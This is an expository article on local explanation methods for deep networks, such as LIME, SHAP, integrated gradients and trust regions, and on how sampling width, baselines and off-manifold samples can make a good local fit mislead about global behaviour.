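# Local explanations of deep networks and the data manifold: why a good local fit can mislead about global behaviour

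## What does it mean to explain a network on one part of its data?

A deep neural network turns a long list of numbers into one number, or a few, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, often billions of them. A person could read every constant and still not know why the network labelled one photograph a dog and the next a wolf. A local explanation partly solves this problem by replacing the network, near one input or on one small region of inputs, with a formula, rule or diagram short enough to follow. A global explanation is meant to hold for every input on which people use the network. The two are easy to confuse because a short formula looks the same whether it holds for one photograph or for all.

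### The network and its inputs

A network that takes d numbers and returns one is a function f: ℝᵈ → ℝ. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the output might be the probability that the picture shows a dog. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 150,528. Each such photograph is a point in a space with d dimensions, and f gives a value at every point in that space, including points that no camera will ever produce.

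A pixel grid filled with random values almost always looks like static. The data distribution (how often each input turns up in use) therefore puts nearly all its weight on a tiny, structured part of the space of possible images. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) gives the example of two frames from a film of a dog walking in a park. The frames are very close in pixel space, yet other grids just as close to the first frame need not look like real pictures. A photograph can be changed into other realistic ones, for example by adding light or moving the dog's paw slightly forward, but only along a few of the available directions in pixel space.

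The manifold hypothesis is that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, even if it curves overall. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a globe is a two-dimensional one. An input is on-manifold if it resembles inputs that really occur, and off-manifold if it is unlike any of them. The manifold of photographs must be curved. If it were flat, the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images would also lie on it, but that average is not a natural image (*The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning*, 2020).

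The way pictures were made sometimes tells us how many dimensions their manifold has. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes a set of 698 pictures of a face sculpture, each with 64 by 64 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the pictures should lie near a three-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions. For ordinary photographs nobody knows the number of dimensions, so researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 2ᵐ in m dimensions, so researchers can estimate m from how fast the number of neighbours grows.

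Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied an estimator of this type to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their estimates ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. For handwritten digits, the estimates ranged from 7 to 13. To check the method, they generated dog pictures by varying only ten numbers, and the estimates settled at around ten.

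The exact figures are unreliable. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that common estimators give values far too low when the true dimension is high, so people usually read such numbers as lower bounds. Estimates can also be too high. For the face sculpture, whose dimension should be three, eight estimators gave values from 3.5 to 25.7. Still, even if the ImageNet figure were too low by a factor of ten, the manifold would have about 430 dimensions in a space of 150,528, and a gap of that size is enough for the argument about explanations.

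Schulte and Rügamer say the validity of the manifold hypothesis is debated, and cite evidence for a looser version in which images of each class lie on a separate piece, possibly with its own dimension. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the low-dimensional set is not formally guaranteed to have the mathematical properties of a manifold.

Text is a harder case. A language model first turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within a growing distance of a given token. On a smooth manifold, the count should grow at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale. In all four open models they tested, including GPT2, they found tokens where the rate changes abruptly, and the local dimension varied widely across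 the vocabulary. So the token embeddings do not form a manifold in the strict sense. The weaker claim that real text makes up a tiny share of all possible strings of tokens still holds, and for most purposes "on-manifold" needs to mean only that.

### Directions along the data and off the data

In a simple example, each input has just two numbers, and all real data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At the top of the circle, the point (0, 1), the horizontal direction is tangent to the circle and runs along the data, while the vertical direction is normal (at right angles) to the circle and leads off the data. A horizontal step of 0.1 lands at (0.1, 1), about 0.005 from the circle. An upward step of the same length lands 0.1 from it, about twenty times as far. For steps of 0.01 the ratio grows to about two hundred, so small tangent steps stay almost on the data, unlike normal steps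 of the same length.

Images work the same way, with more directions of each kind. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the tangent directions at an image as the slight changes that keep it natural. In one of the paper's datasets, a generative model draws 1,024-pixel digits from 10 underlying numbers, so each image has 10 independent tangent directions and 1,014 normal ones. Any change to the image splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. So does a feature attribution, which scores each input feature (here each pixel) for its contribution to the output. A random change has only about √(10/1024), or a tenth, of its length in the tangent part, so it is almost entirely a change that no real digit would undergo.

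The split matters because with real data we can observe the network's behaviour only along the manifold. Suppose all real inputs lie on the unit circle, and take two functions on the plane, f₁(x, y) = x and f₂(x, y) = x + 5(x² + y² − 1). The bracket is zero on the circle, so the functions agree on every real input. At the top of the circle, both increase at a rate of 1 in the x direction. In the y direction, f₁ does not change, while f₂ increases at a rate of 10. Someone who treats all directions equally will conclude that x matters most to f₁ there and y matters most to f₂, even though no real input could distinguish the two functions.

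### Surrogates and how to judge them

*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation broadly, as any information that helps a user understand why a model decides as it does. A narrower notion, the surrogate, is easier to test. A surrogate is a simple model g fitted to reproduce the outputs of a complex model f. To build one, one chooses some inputs, runs f on them, and fits g to the resulting input-output pairs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents the best-known local version, LIME, which picks g from a family of readable models such as linear formulas or decision trees. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the black box with high fidelity on a suitable region of the input space. Complexity, fidelity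 and the region each need a definition.

The complexity of an explanation g is how much a reader has to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues write it as Ω(g) and suggest measuring it by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula. A linear formula has a simple form, but one with a thousand non-zero weights is practically unreadable.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's. For outputs that are probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the mismatch as

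D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

the average squared difference over inputs X from a stated evaluation distribution. Lower values mean higher fidelity. The evaluation distribution need not be the fitting distribution, the one that supplied the inputs for fitting g, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on the other. A fidelity score without a named evaluation distribution is therefore incomplete. It is also no measure of truth: if the network mistakes huskies for wolves because of snow in the background, a surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake.

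Because D is an average, it can hide a region where the surrogate fits poorly. Suppose 5% of the evaluation inputs lie close to the photograph in question, and the mismatch is 0.2 on those inputs and 0.01 on the rest. D is then 0.0195, which looks fine, even though the surrogate fits worst near the photograph that someone wanted explained.

Coverage is either the size of the region or the share of the data for which an explanation is meant to hold. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use the radius of a ball around the input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit. The two measures can differ greatly in high dimensions, since a large ball around a photograph contains mostly images of random noise and may contain hardly any other photographs.

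Some explanations of language models name a circuit, a set of internal parts and connections said to produce a behaviour. A circuit is also a small description that should account for what the network does on certain inputs, so the same three yardsticks apply to it.

### Why a smaller region allows a simpler model

Molnar's textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* uses the price of flats as an example. Price may not rise in a straight line with size over a whole city, but around one flat of 100 square metres, a straight line may fit very well for sizes between 90 and 110.

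The accuracy gained by explaining only part of the data is easy to compute for a simple curve. For f(x) = x² between −1 and 1, the straight line with the smallest worst error is flat at a height of 0.5. It misses by up to 0.5 and gives x no influence. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the best line has a slope of 1 and never misses by more than 0.005. For a stretch reaching r to either side of its centre, the best line's worst error is r²/2, so halving the stretch cuts the error to a quarter with no increase in complexity.

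*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves the general version. Rao measures the complexity of a surrogate g by the length of the shortest program that computes it. For any fixed limit on this complexity, the smallest achievable worst-case error on a neighbourhood is never greater than the smallest achievable worst-case error on the whole input space. This is because the best global surrogate is also a candidate on the neighbourhood, and its largest error there cannot be greater than its largest error anywhere. The lemma shows only that the best local fit is no worse than the best global one, and how much better it is depends on f.

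Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true for worst-case error but not for average error, as the surrogate that fits badly on 5% of the data shows. They also warn that a good local fit does not imply a good global one, which is true for both kinds of error.

Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, then chose one input to explain. They drew discs of several sizes around it, sampled 2,000 points from each, and fitted a logistic regression, whose boundary is a straight line, to the network's outputs. Agreement with the network improved as the disc shrank, then levelled off. But the weight on the first feature also changed sign, from positive in the largest disc to negative in the smaller ones. A reader who saw only one of these surrogates would conclude that the feature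 counts for or against the outcome depending on a radius somebody else had picked.

Almost any smooth function is nearly a straight line on a small enough region, so a near-perfect fit there is easy to get and doesn't show how the network behaves just outside it. The smallest disc is therefore not automatically the best choice either. Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that, at equal fidelity and complexity, the surrogate with more coverage is preferable.

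### What the explanation approximates

A local explanation approximates a network's behaviour over the data manifold, one patch at a time. "Local approximation on the data manifold" could also refer to finding the low-dimensional surface that the data lie on and how it bends. That is the aim of manifold learning, a family of methods that "reveal the geometric shape of high-dimensional point clouds" (Meila and Zhang, 2023, *Manifold learning*).

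Local explanations are usually compared to the maps in an atlas, which together cover a round globe and are each accurate over a small area. The comparison works if the reader distinguishes the globe from what is mapped on it. Suppose the globe's surface is the data manifold and the temperature at each place is the network's output. A local explanation is then a rule such as "one degree colder for every 150 kilometres north", which may work well for one country. The rule describes the temperature, not the shape of the Earth. But the surface determines where the rule should be checked, so a temperature measured deep underground would be a poor reason to change it.

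The comparison leaves open how closely the simple rule for one patch matches the network, over what distance, and on inputs that really occur. It also leaves open whether the patches can be combined to describe the whole network. For example, the curve x² has slope 1 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = −0.5. Both slopes are correct, but their average is zero, which is wrong at both points.

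## How is a local explanation fitted, and what does it measure?

A network's formula is too long for anyone to work out its slope at a point by hand, and when the inputs are words or pixels it isn't obvious what a slope would mean. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, avoids both problems by running the network on altered copies of one input and fitting a short linear formula to the results. Several other attribution methods do much the same thing with copies altered in different ways.

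### LIME step by step

LIME first divides the input x into units that a person can interpret. These are words in a text and super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in a photograph, since a single pixel means little on its own. LIME then represents x as a row of switches, one for each word or patch, all set to 1. Setting a switch to 0 deletes the word or greys out the patch.

The method then makes perturbed copies of the input by switching off random sets of words or patches. The explanation uses each copy's switch setting z′, which records which words or patches are off. The network takes the copy itself, z, such as the shortened text, and outputs f(z).

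Copies that differ a lot from x should count for less. Ribeiro and colleagues give each copy the weight

π(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)²/σ²),

where dist is cosine distance for text and ordinary straight-line distance for images. The constant σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to x has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has weight 0.02.

Last comes the fit. LIME looks for the readable model g that minimises

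Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over all the copies. The first term is the weighted mismatch between surrogate and network, and Ω(g) is the complexity penalty. For a linear g, Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty zero for up to K non-zero weights and infinite beyond that, so K is a hard limit on the length of the explanation. Trying every set of K words would take too long. They therefore choose K words with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and refit the weights of those words by least squares. With 5,000 copies, this took them under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. For Inception, a large image network, it took about ten minutes.

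A two-word review shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a probability of 0.8 of being positive, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. Let the full phrase have weight 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.25. The weighted average output is 0.667 over the copies that contain "not" and 0.233 over those that don't, so "not" gets a coefficient of 0.433. For "bad" the two averages are 0.567 and 0.433, so its coefficient is 0.133. Subtracting averages works here because the two words are independent under these weights. The fitted formula has an intercept of 0.144 and gives "not bad" a score of 0.711 instead of 0.8. No linear formula can match all four outputs, because "bad" lowers the score on its own but raises it after "not".

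Even a rough fit can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, the top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A reader can spot this kind of problem just by seeing which words are on the list, so the exact coefficients hardly matter.

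The switches also restrict what LIME can express. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why. If the network is strongly curved even close to x, there may be no faithful linear formula. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user with the explanation.

### Gradients, path averages and Shapley values

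Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each finds

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)],

where g ranges over linear models, ξ is a random change to the input x, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on the changed input. The methods differ in how they draw ξ (the neighbourhood) and in what they use for ℓ (the loss).

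The fit can use either of two losses: squared error, which LIME uses, compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their gradients. A linear g has the same gradient everywhere, and the gradient with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients of f is their mean. Gradient matching with a linear g therefore always gives an average gradient of f, and the only remaining choice is where to take the average.

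The plain gradient of f at x is the case of a vanishingly small neighbourhood. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of x with added Gaussian noise. Integrated gradients averages it along the straight line to x from a baseline b, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It then multiplies each average slope by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

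These scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) to show why the method averages gradients. The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but by x = 1 it has levelled off and its gradient is only 0.034. The gradient alone would suggest that the feature barely matters, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it the full 0.993.

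SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It starts from a baseline, switches the features on one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages these credits over all possible orders. In the two-word review, switching on "not" first changes the score by −0.1, and "bad" then adds 0.4. In the other order, "bad" changes the score by −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.7. The averages are 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which add up to the difference between the review's score of 0.8 and the baseline of 0.5.

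With d features there are 2ᵈ switch settings, too many to try when d is large, so KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits a weighted regression like LIME's. A copy with k of its d features switched on gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) k (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. For ten features the weight is 0.1 at k = 9 and also at k = 1, but only 0.0014 at k = 5. A copy with only one feature left therefore gets the same weight as a copy with only one missing. SHAP is local in that its scores belong to one input, but many of the copies used to compute them are far from that input. The scores also depend on whether the values that replace absent features respect their correlations with the features that remain.

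The table below restates the correspondence that Han and colleagues derived. C-LIME is a version of LIME that handles continuous features without using switches. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in output.

| Method | Inputs on which f and g are compared | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
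| Gradient | x plus vanishing noise | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | the line from the baseline to x | slopes |
| Gradient × input | the last stretch of that line, next to x | slopes |
| LIME | x with random features off, close copies favoured | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features off, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature off at a time | outputs |

Not every method fits the scheme. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from a late layer of an image network, and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the layers under a rule that preserves their total. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy covers both by listing five choices that may define a method: how to represent a missing feature, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbed copies, and the rule for passing scores between layers. Drawing mainly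 on work published up to the end of 2024, they conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, because each defines importance through such choices.

### Why two correct methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree even on a linear model. For f(x) = x₁ + 5x₂ at the input (10, 1), the gradient is (1, 5), so x₂ seems to matter most. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP all give (10, 5), so x₁ seems to matter most. All these methods are exact here, but they measure different things. The gradient is the effect of adding one unit to each feature, while the other scores are the effect of raising each feature from zero to its current value. Han and colleagues state the general rule that, on a linear model, methods that add noise recover the weights, while methods that scale or delete features recover the weights multiplied by the input.

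The baseline alone can also change the answer. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). They get (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), where x₁ is already at its final value and only x₂ moves.

Han and colleagues tested their account on a network with three hidden layers that predicted life expectancy from 20 national health and economic statistics. They explained 100 predictions with seven of the methods. The scores formed two clusters, one from SmoothGrad and the plain gradient and the other from LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) had found part of this pattern mathematically, showing that for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a super-pixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

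To test which methods best identified unimportant features, they then perturbed the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. The second cluster did best when those features were set to zero, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Each group did best on the test that used its own kind of perturbation, so a benchmark may not settle which method is better.

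Their "no free lunch" theorem formalises this point. Let δ be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the chosen simple type can achieve over the whole input space. However well a surrogate of this type fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least δ. This follows because the surrogate must have an error of at least δ somewhere, and one can draw a neighbourhood that includes that place. The theorem does not show that this other neighbourhood is close to x or contains any real data, so it is weaker than its name suggests. It does rule out a single explanation that is best for all purposes, unless the network is already as simple as the surrogate.

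Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods across four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a perturbation distribution and a treatment of missing features. If integrated gradients and SHAP rank features differently, they may be measuring different things, but if integrated gradients gives two rankings under identical settings, something is wrong with the computation. This seems right, though it makes almost any score easy to defend as correct on its own terms. Choosing the question before running the method protects against that. For example, a borrower who wants to know what a slightly higher income would do needs something like a gradient, while one who asks why their score is below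 the average needs a comparison with the average.

### What LIME's coefficients are

Numerical features in a table, such as those in loan records, have no natural "off" value. The standard LIME software divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, that each hold an equal share of the training data. A feature's switch is 1 if a sample falls in the same bin as x and 0 otherwise. To make a sample, the software picks a bin at random for each feature separately, then a value inside that bin. This ignores correlations between features, so some samples combine values in ways that no real record does.

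The fit is a weighted least-squares problem, which has an exact solution. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived it for a linear f, Gaussian samples and weights based on straight-line distance. With enough samples, the coefficients converge to fixed values. Each is proportional to the slope of f in that feature, so features that f doesn't use get a coefficient of zero.

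The constant relating a feature's slope to its LIME coefficient can differ between features and change with the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that have no effect. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although f is equally steep in both. When they reduced the width to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation while x₁ stayed.

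This happens because each coefficient, as in the two-word review, is the weighted average output for samples in x's bin minus the weighted average for the rest. For a linear f, this equals the slope times the difference between the feature's average inside the bin and its average outside. Changing the width shifts both averages, and at some widths they can coincide, making the coefficient zero however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's value at x generally differs from f(x), even for a linear f.

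*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the default software, whose weights depend on how many features fall in a different bin from x, and to any bounded f. For a linear f, the width then no longer affects the coefficients, but the number of bins can make a feature's coefficient zero even if f depends on that feature. Suppose the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and x is 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and x is in the third bin. That bin's average exceeds the mean of the other three by 3.33, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and x is in the middle bin. The other four averages also have a mean of 0, so the coefficient is 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close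 to zero.

For a non-linear f, the width matters again. All the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, and they approach fixed values as it grows. In between, a coefficient can change sign, as it did for one of the four features that Garreau and von Luxburg plotted for a smooth regression model trained on wine data. They call this "a worrying phenomenon". They advise using a large width and consider the default satisfactory.

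A large width makes the coefficients more stable but less local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features. At that width, a sample that differs from x in every bin still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51. The default explanation is therefore close to a comparison, over the whole table, between records that share a bin with x and records that don't. Explanations for inputs in the same bins differ only by sampling noise, but they can differ considerably for inputs on either side of a bin's edge.

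*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived a similar formula for text, where there are no bins, and found that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees.

### A cubic whose explanation changes sign

The sign of the fitted slope can depend on the sampling width even without bins. For example, the function f(x) = x³ − 3x falls from 2 at x = −1 to −2 at x = 1 and rises everywhere else. To explain it at x = 0, we draw samples from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and fit a straight line by least squares.

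The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. For this distribution, the average of x² is s² and the average of x⁴ is 3s⁴, so

slope = (3s⁴ − 3s²)/s² = 3(s² − 1).

Averaging the derivative f′(x) = 3x² − 3 over the samples gives the same result, 3s² − 3. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that with Gaussian samples the least-squares coefficients always equal the average gradient, in any number of dimensions. C-LIME, which uses the function's outputs, therefore converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which uses its slopes.

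To see how well the line fits, one can use R², the share of the variation in f that the line accounts for. Since the average of x⁶ is 15s⁶, it works out as

R² = 3(s² − 1)² / (5s⁴ − 6s² + 3),

and the average squared error of the line is 6s⁶.

| Spread s | Slope | R² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.97 | 0.9999 | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | +9 | 0.46 | 384 |

With a spread of 0.1, the feature lowers the output and the fit is almost perfect. With a spread of 1, the feature seems to have no effect, although f swings between 2 and −2 inside that range. With a spread of 2, it seems to raise the output strongly. Near s = 1, a small change in the spread reverses the sign of the slope, from −0.57 at s = 0.9 to +0.63 at s = 1.1. Each slope is the correct average derivative for its neighbourhood, and the differences do not come from sampling noise or programming errors.

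The slope of +9 is also a poor guide to most of the samples it came from. For x between 0 and √3, the line predicts a positive output but f is negative, and for x between −√3 and 0 the signs are reversed. About 61% of the samples at s = 2 fall between −√3 and √3, but a few distant samples, where x³ is large in magnitude, outweigh them in the fit.

R² is a useful warning at s = 1, where the slope alone would suggest that the feature is irrelevant. But it is a poor guide for choosing the width, because it is highest for the smallest neighbourhoods, where almost any smooth function looks straight, and it rises again between s = 1 and s = 2 while the squared error grows 64-fold. A slope should therefore be reported with both its width and its fit.

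Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute value of the gradient, which avoids the cancellation. At s = 1 the result is 2.9 instead of 0, but a reader can't tell whether the feature raises or lowers the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that the absolute version is also no longer the gradient of any smoothed copy of the model.

Agarwal and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the explanations of two nearby inputs can differ. The limit rises as the width shrinks, so very small widths give a weaker guarantee that the explanations will be similar. In their experiments, explanations settled with fewer samples at smaller widths, but a stable estimate at one input doesn't guarantee similar explanations at neighbouring inputs.

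*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) formalises what a user learns about f from a local explanation. The user starts with a set of functions that f might be, sees the prediction at x and the explanation, and asks how much more the explanation narrows the set than the prediction alone would. Common explanations are uninformative in this sense under weak or no assumptions about f, but they become informative once the user can assume that f is simple or robust. For the cubic, a slope of −2.97 at 0 with s = 0.1 is consistent with both a line that keeps falling and a curve that turns upwards at x = 1. To choose between them, the user needs to know how quickly the slope of f can change.

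## How far from the input does a local explanation hold?

A slope fitted at one input can be correct at that input but have the wrong sign a short distance away, as with the cubic. Average fidelity is a poor measure of how far the slope holds, because most sampling schemes put very few samples near the input being explained.

### An average can hide failure at the explained input

Burger divides a neighbourhood into separate regions A₁ to A_K and writes the overall mismatch as

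D = Σ μ(Aₖ) Dₖ,

where μ(Aₖ) is the share of the evaluation inputs that fall in Aₖ, and Dₖ is the mismatch within that region.

To see how much the weighting matters, Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents and chose 50 points on its decision boundary, where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each point, Burger drew 3,000 samples from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions, and tested it on 4,500 new samples from the same Gaussian.

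| Distance from the explained point | Share of test samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Skill compares the surrogate with a forecast r that gives the same probability everywhere, namely the network's average output on the fitting samples:

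skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, and 0 means no improvement on the constant. Over the whole neighbourhood, the surrogate removed about three quarters of the constant's error, but within 0.3 of the explained point it removed only about a quarter. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

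This is probably because the network's probability changes from near 0 to near 1 within a short distance of the boundary, while farther out it is flat and easy to match. Since all 50 points lie on the boundary, the experiment provides little evidence about inputs that the network classifies confidently. The Gaussian was also very wide for this task. Each crescent is half a circle of radius 1, so a standard deviation of 1 covers much of the dataset, and a narrower Gaussian would probably have given a better fit near the centre. But samples near the centre become rarer as the number of features grows. The share of samples from this Gaussian that land within 0.3 of the centre falls from about 4% in two dimensions to about 1.5 in a billion in ten.

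*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) had shown a similar problem with LIME. For tabular data, LIME draws its samples from the whole range of the dataset. Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on the crescents and used LIME to explain its predictions at three widely separated points. The three fitted boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each point. The surrogates also matched the forest less closely in small balls around the points than in large ones. Features that matter across the whole dataset had hidden those that matter only locally, and a narrower kernel only partly fixed this.

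Their own method moves the samples instead. It searches outwards from x in growing spheres until it finds an input that the classifier labels differently, then samples evenly from a ball around that input and fits the surrogate there. The ball straddles the boundary, so it contains both classes. On four tabular datasets, they scored the surrogates by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) in a ball around x with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest data point. Across the datasets, average AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 for default LIME, from 0.67 to 0.87 for LIME with the best kernel width, and from 0.79 to 0.98 for the new method.

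Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has a problem when the ball is too small to reach the boundary. Unlike LIME, their method describes the nearest place where the decision flips. This is useful to a rejected borrower who wants to know what to change, but it gives little information about how the score behaves at the borrower's own record if that place is far away.

### Equal fidelity with different coefficients

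Evaluating a surrogate close to x doesn't help much if the samples there could not exist. Burger measured how often this happens on Adult, a dataset of census records, using five numerical features that included age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Adding independent Gaussian noise to 250 people's records produced physically impossible records 72.9% of the time. Most of these had a negative capital gain or loss, though the dataset records both as zero or more. When both are zero, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the samples. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible ones.

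Preserving correlations did help with the milder problem of combinations that are possible but unusual. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced unusual pairs of these values in 66.4% of samples, and correlated noise in 11.7%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both kinds of noise produced unusual pairs in about 7% of samples.

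Burger then checked whether the choice of samples changes the explanation. The model was a random forest trained on six Adult features, two numerical and four categorical. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's weighted regression to several sets of samples and scored every surrogate on the 50 most similar real records held back from fitting. The reference set consisted of whole records drawn from the person's nearest neighbours. Drawing a second such set changed the top-ranked feature for 8.0% of people. Shuffling each feature separately among the neighbours, which breaks the correlations between features, changed it for 20.4%. Yet the average squared disagreement on the held-back records rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656.

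LIME's own sampler gave a different top feature for 90% of people, with a disagreement of 0.01718. It differs from the reference in both spread and correlations, so the experiment can't show which difference caused this. The shuffling result is more informative. Two surrogates can match a model equally well on real neighbouring records and still rank different features first, much as two functions can agree everywhere on a circle but have different slopes off it. High fidelity near x is therefore stronger evidence that the surrogate predicts the network's outputs there than that its coefficients are right.

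### The largest box in which an explanation holds

Instead of averaging over a fixed neighbourhood, one can fix the acceptable error and ask how large the neighbourhood may be. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, define fidelity at a single input z as 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| and set a threshold θ. The trust region is the largest box around x in which no point falls below the threshold:

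maximise w such that 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| ≥ θ whenever |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ w for every feature i.

The condition must hold at every point in the box, so a low average error is not enough. If the cubic x³ − 3x is explained at 0 by its tangent −3x, the error at z is |z|³. With θ = 0.75, the error can be at most 0.25, so w is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

For a network, nobody can check every point in a box, so the method tests random points. If a box passes, the next trial doubles the width or, if a ceiling is known, goes halfway to it. If a sample fails, it sets a new ceiling, and the next trial is halfway between that ceiling and the last width that passed. For the cubic, widths of 0.25 and 0.5 pass and a width of 1 fails. If the failing sample is at 0.9, the next trial is 0.7. If that fails with a sample at 0.66, the next trials are 0.58 and 0.62, which both pass. Each trial samples only the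 shell between the last box that passed and the new one, because the method has already tested the inner box.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways of spending a budget of Q queries on a shell:

- Uniform sampling spreads all the queries evenly at random.
- Incremental sampling picks random centres and queries points around each. From round to round it uses more centres with fewer points around each.
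- Adaptive sampling also starts from random centres, but keeps dropping the half where the surrogate fits best and spends the remaining queries around the others, where a failure is more likely.

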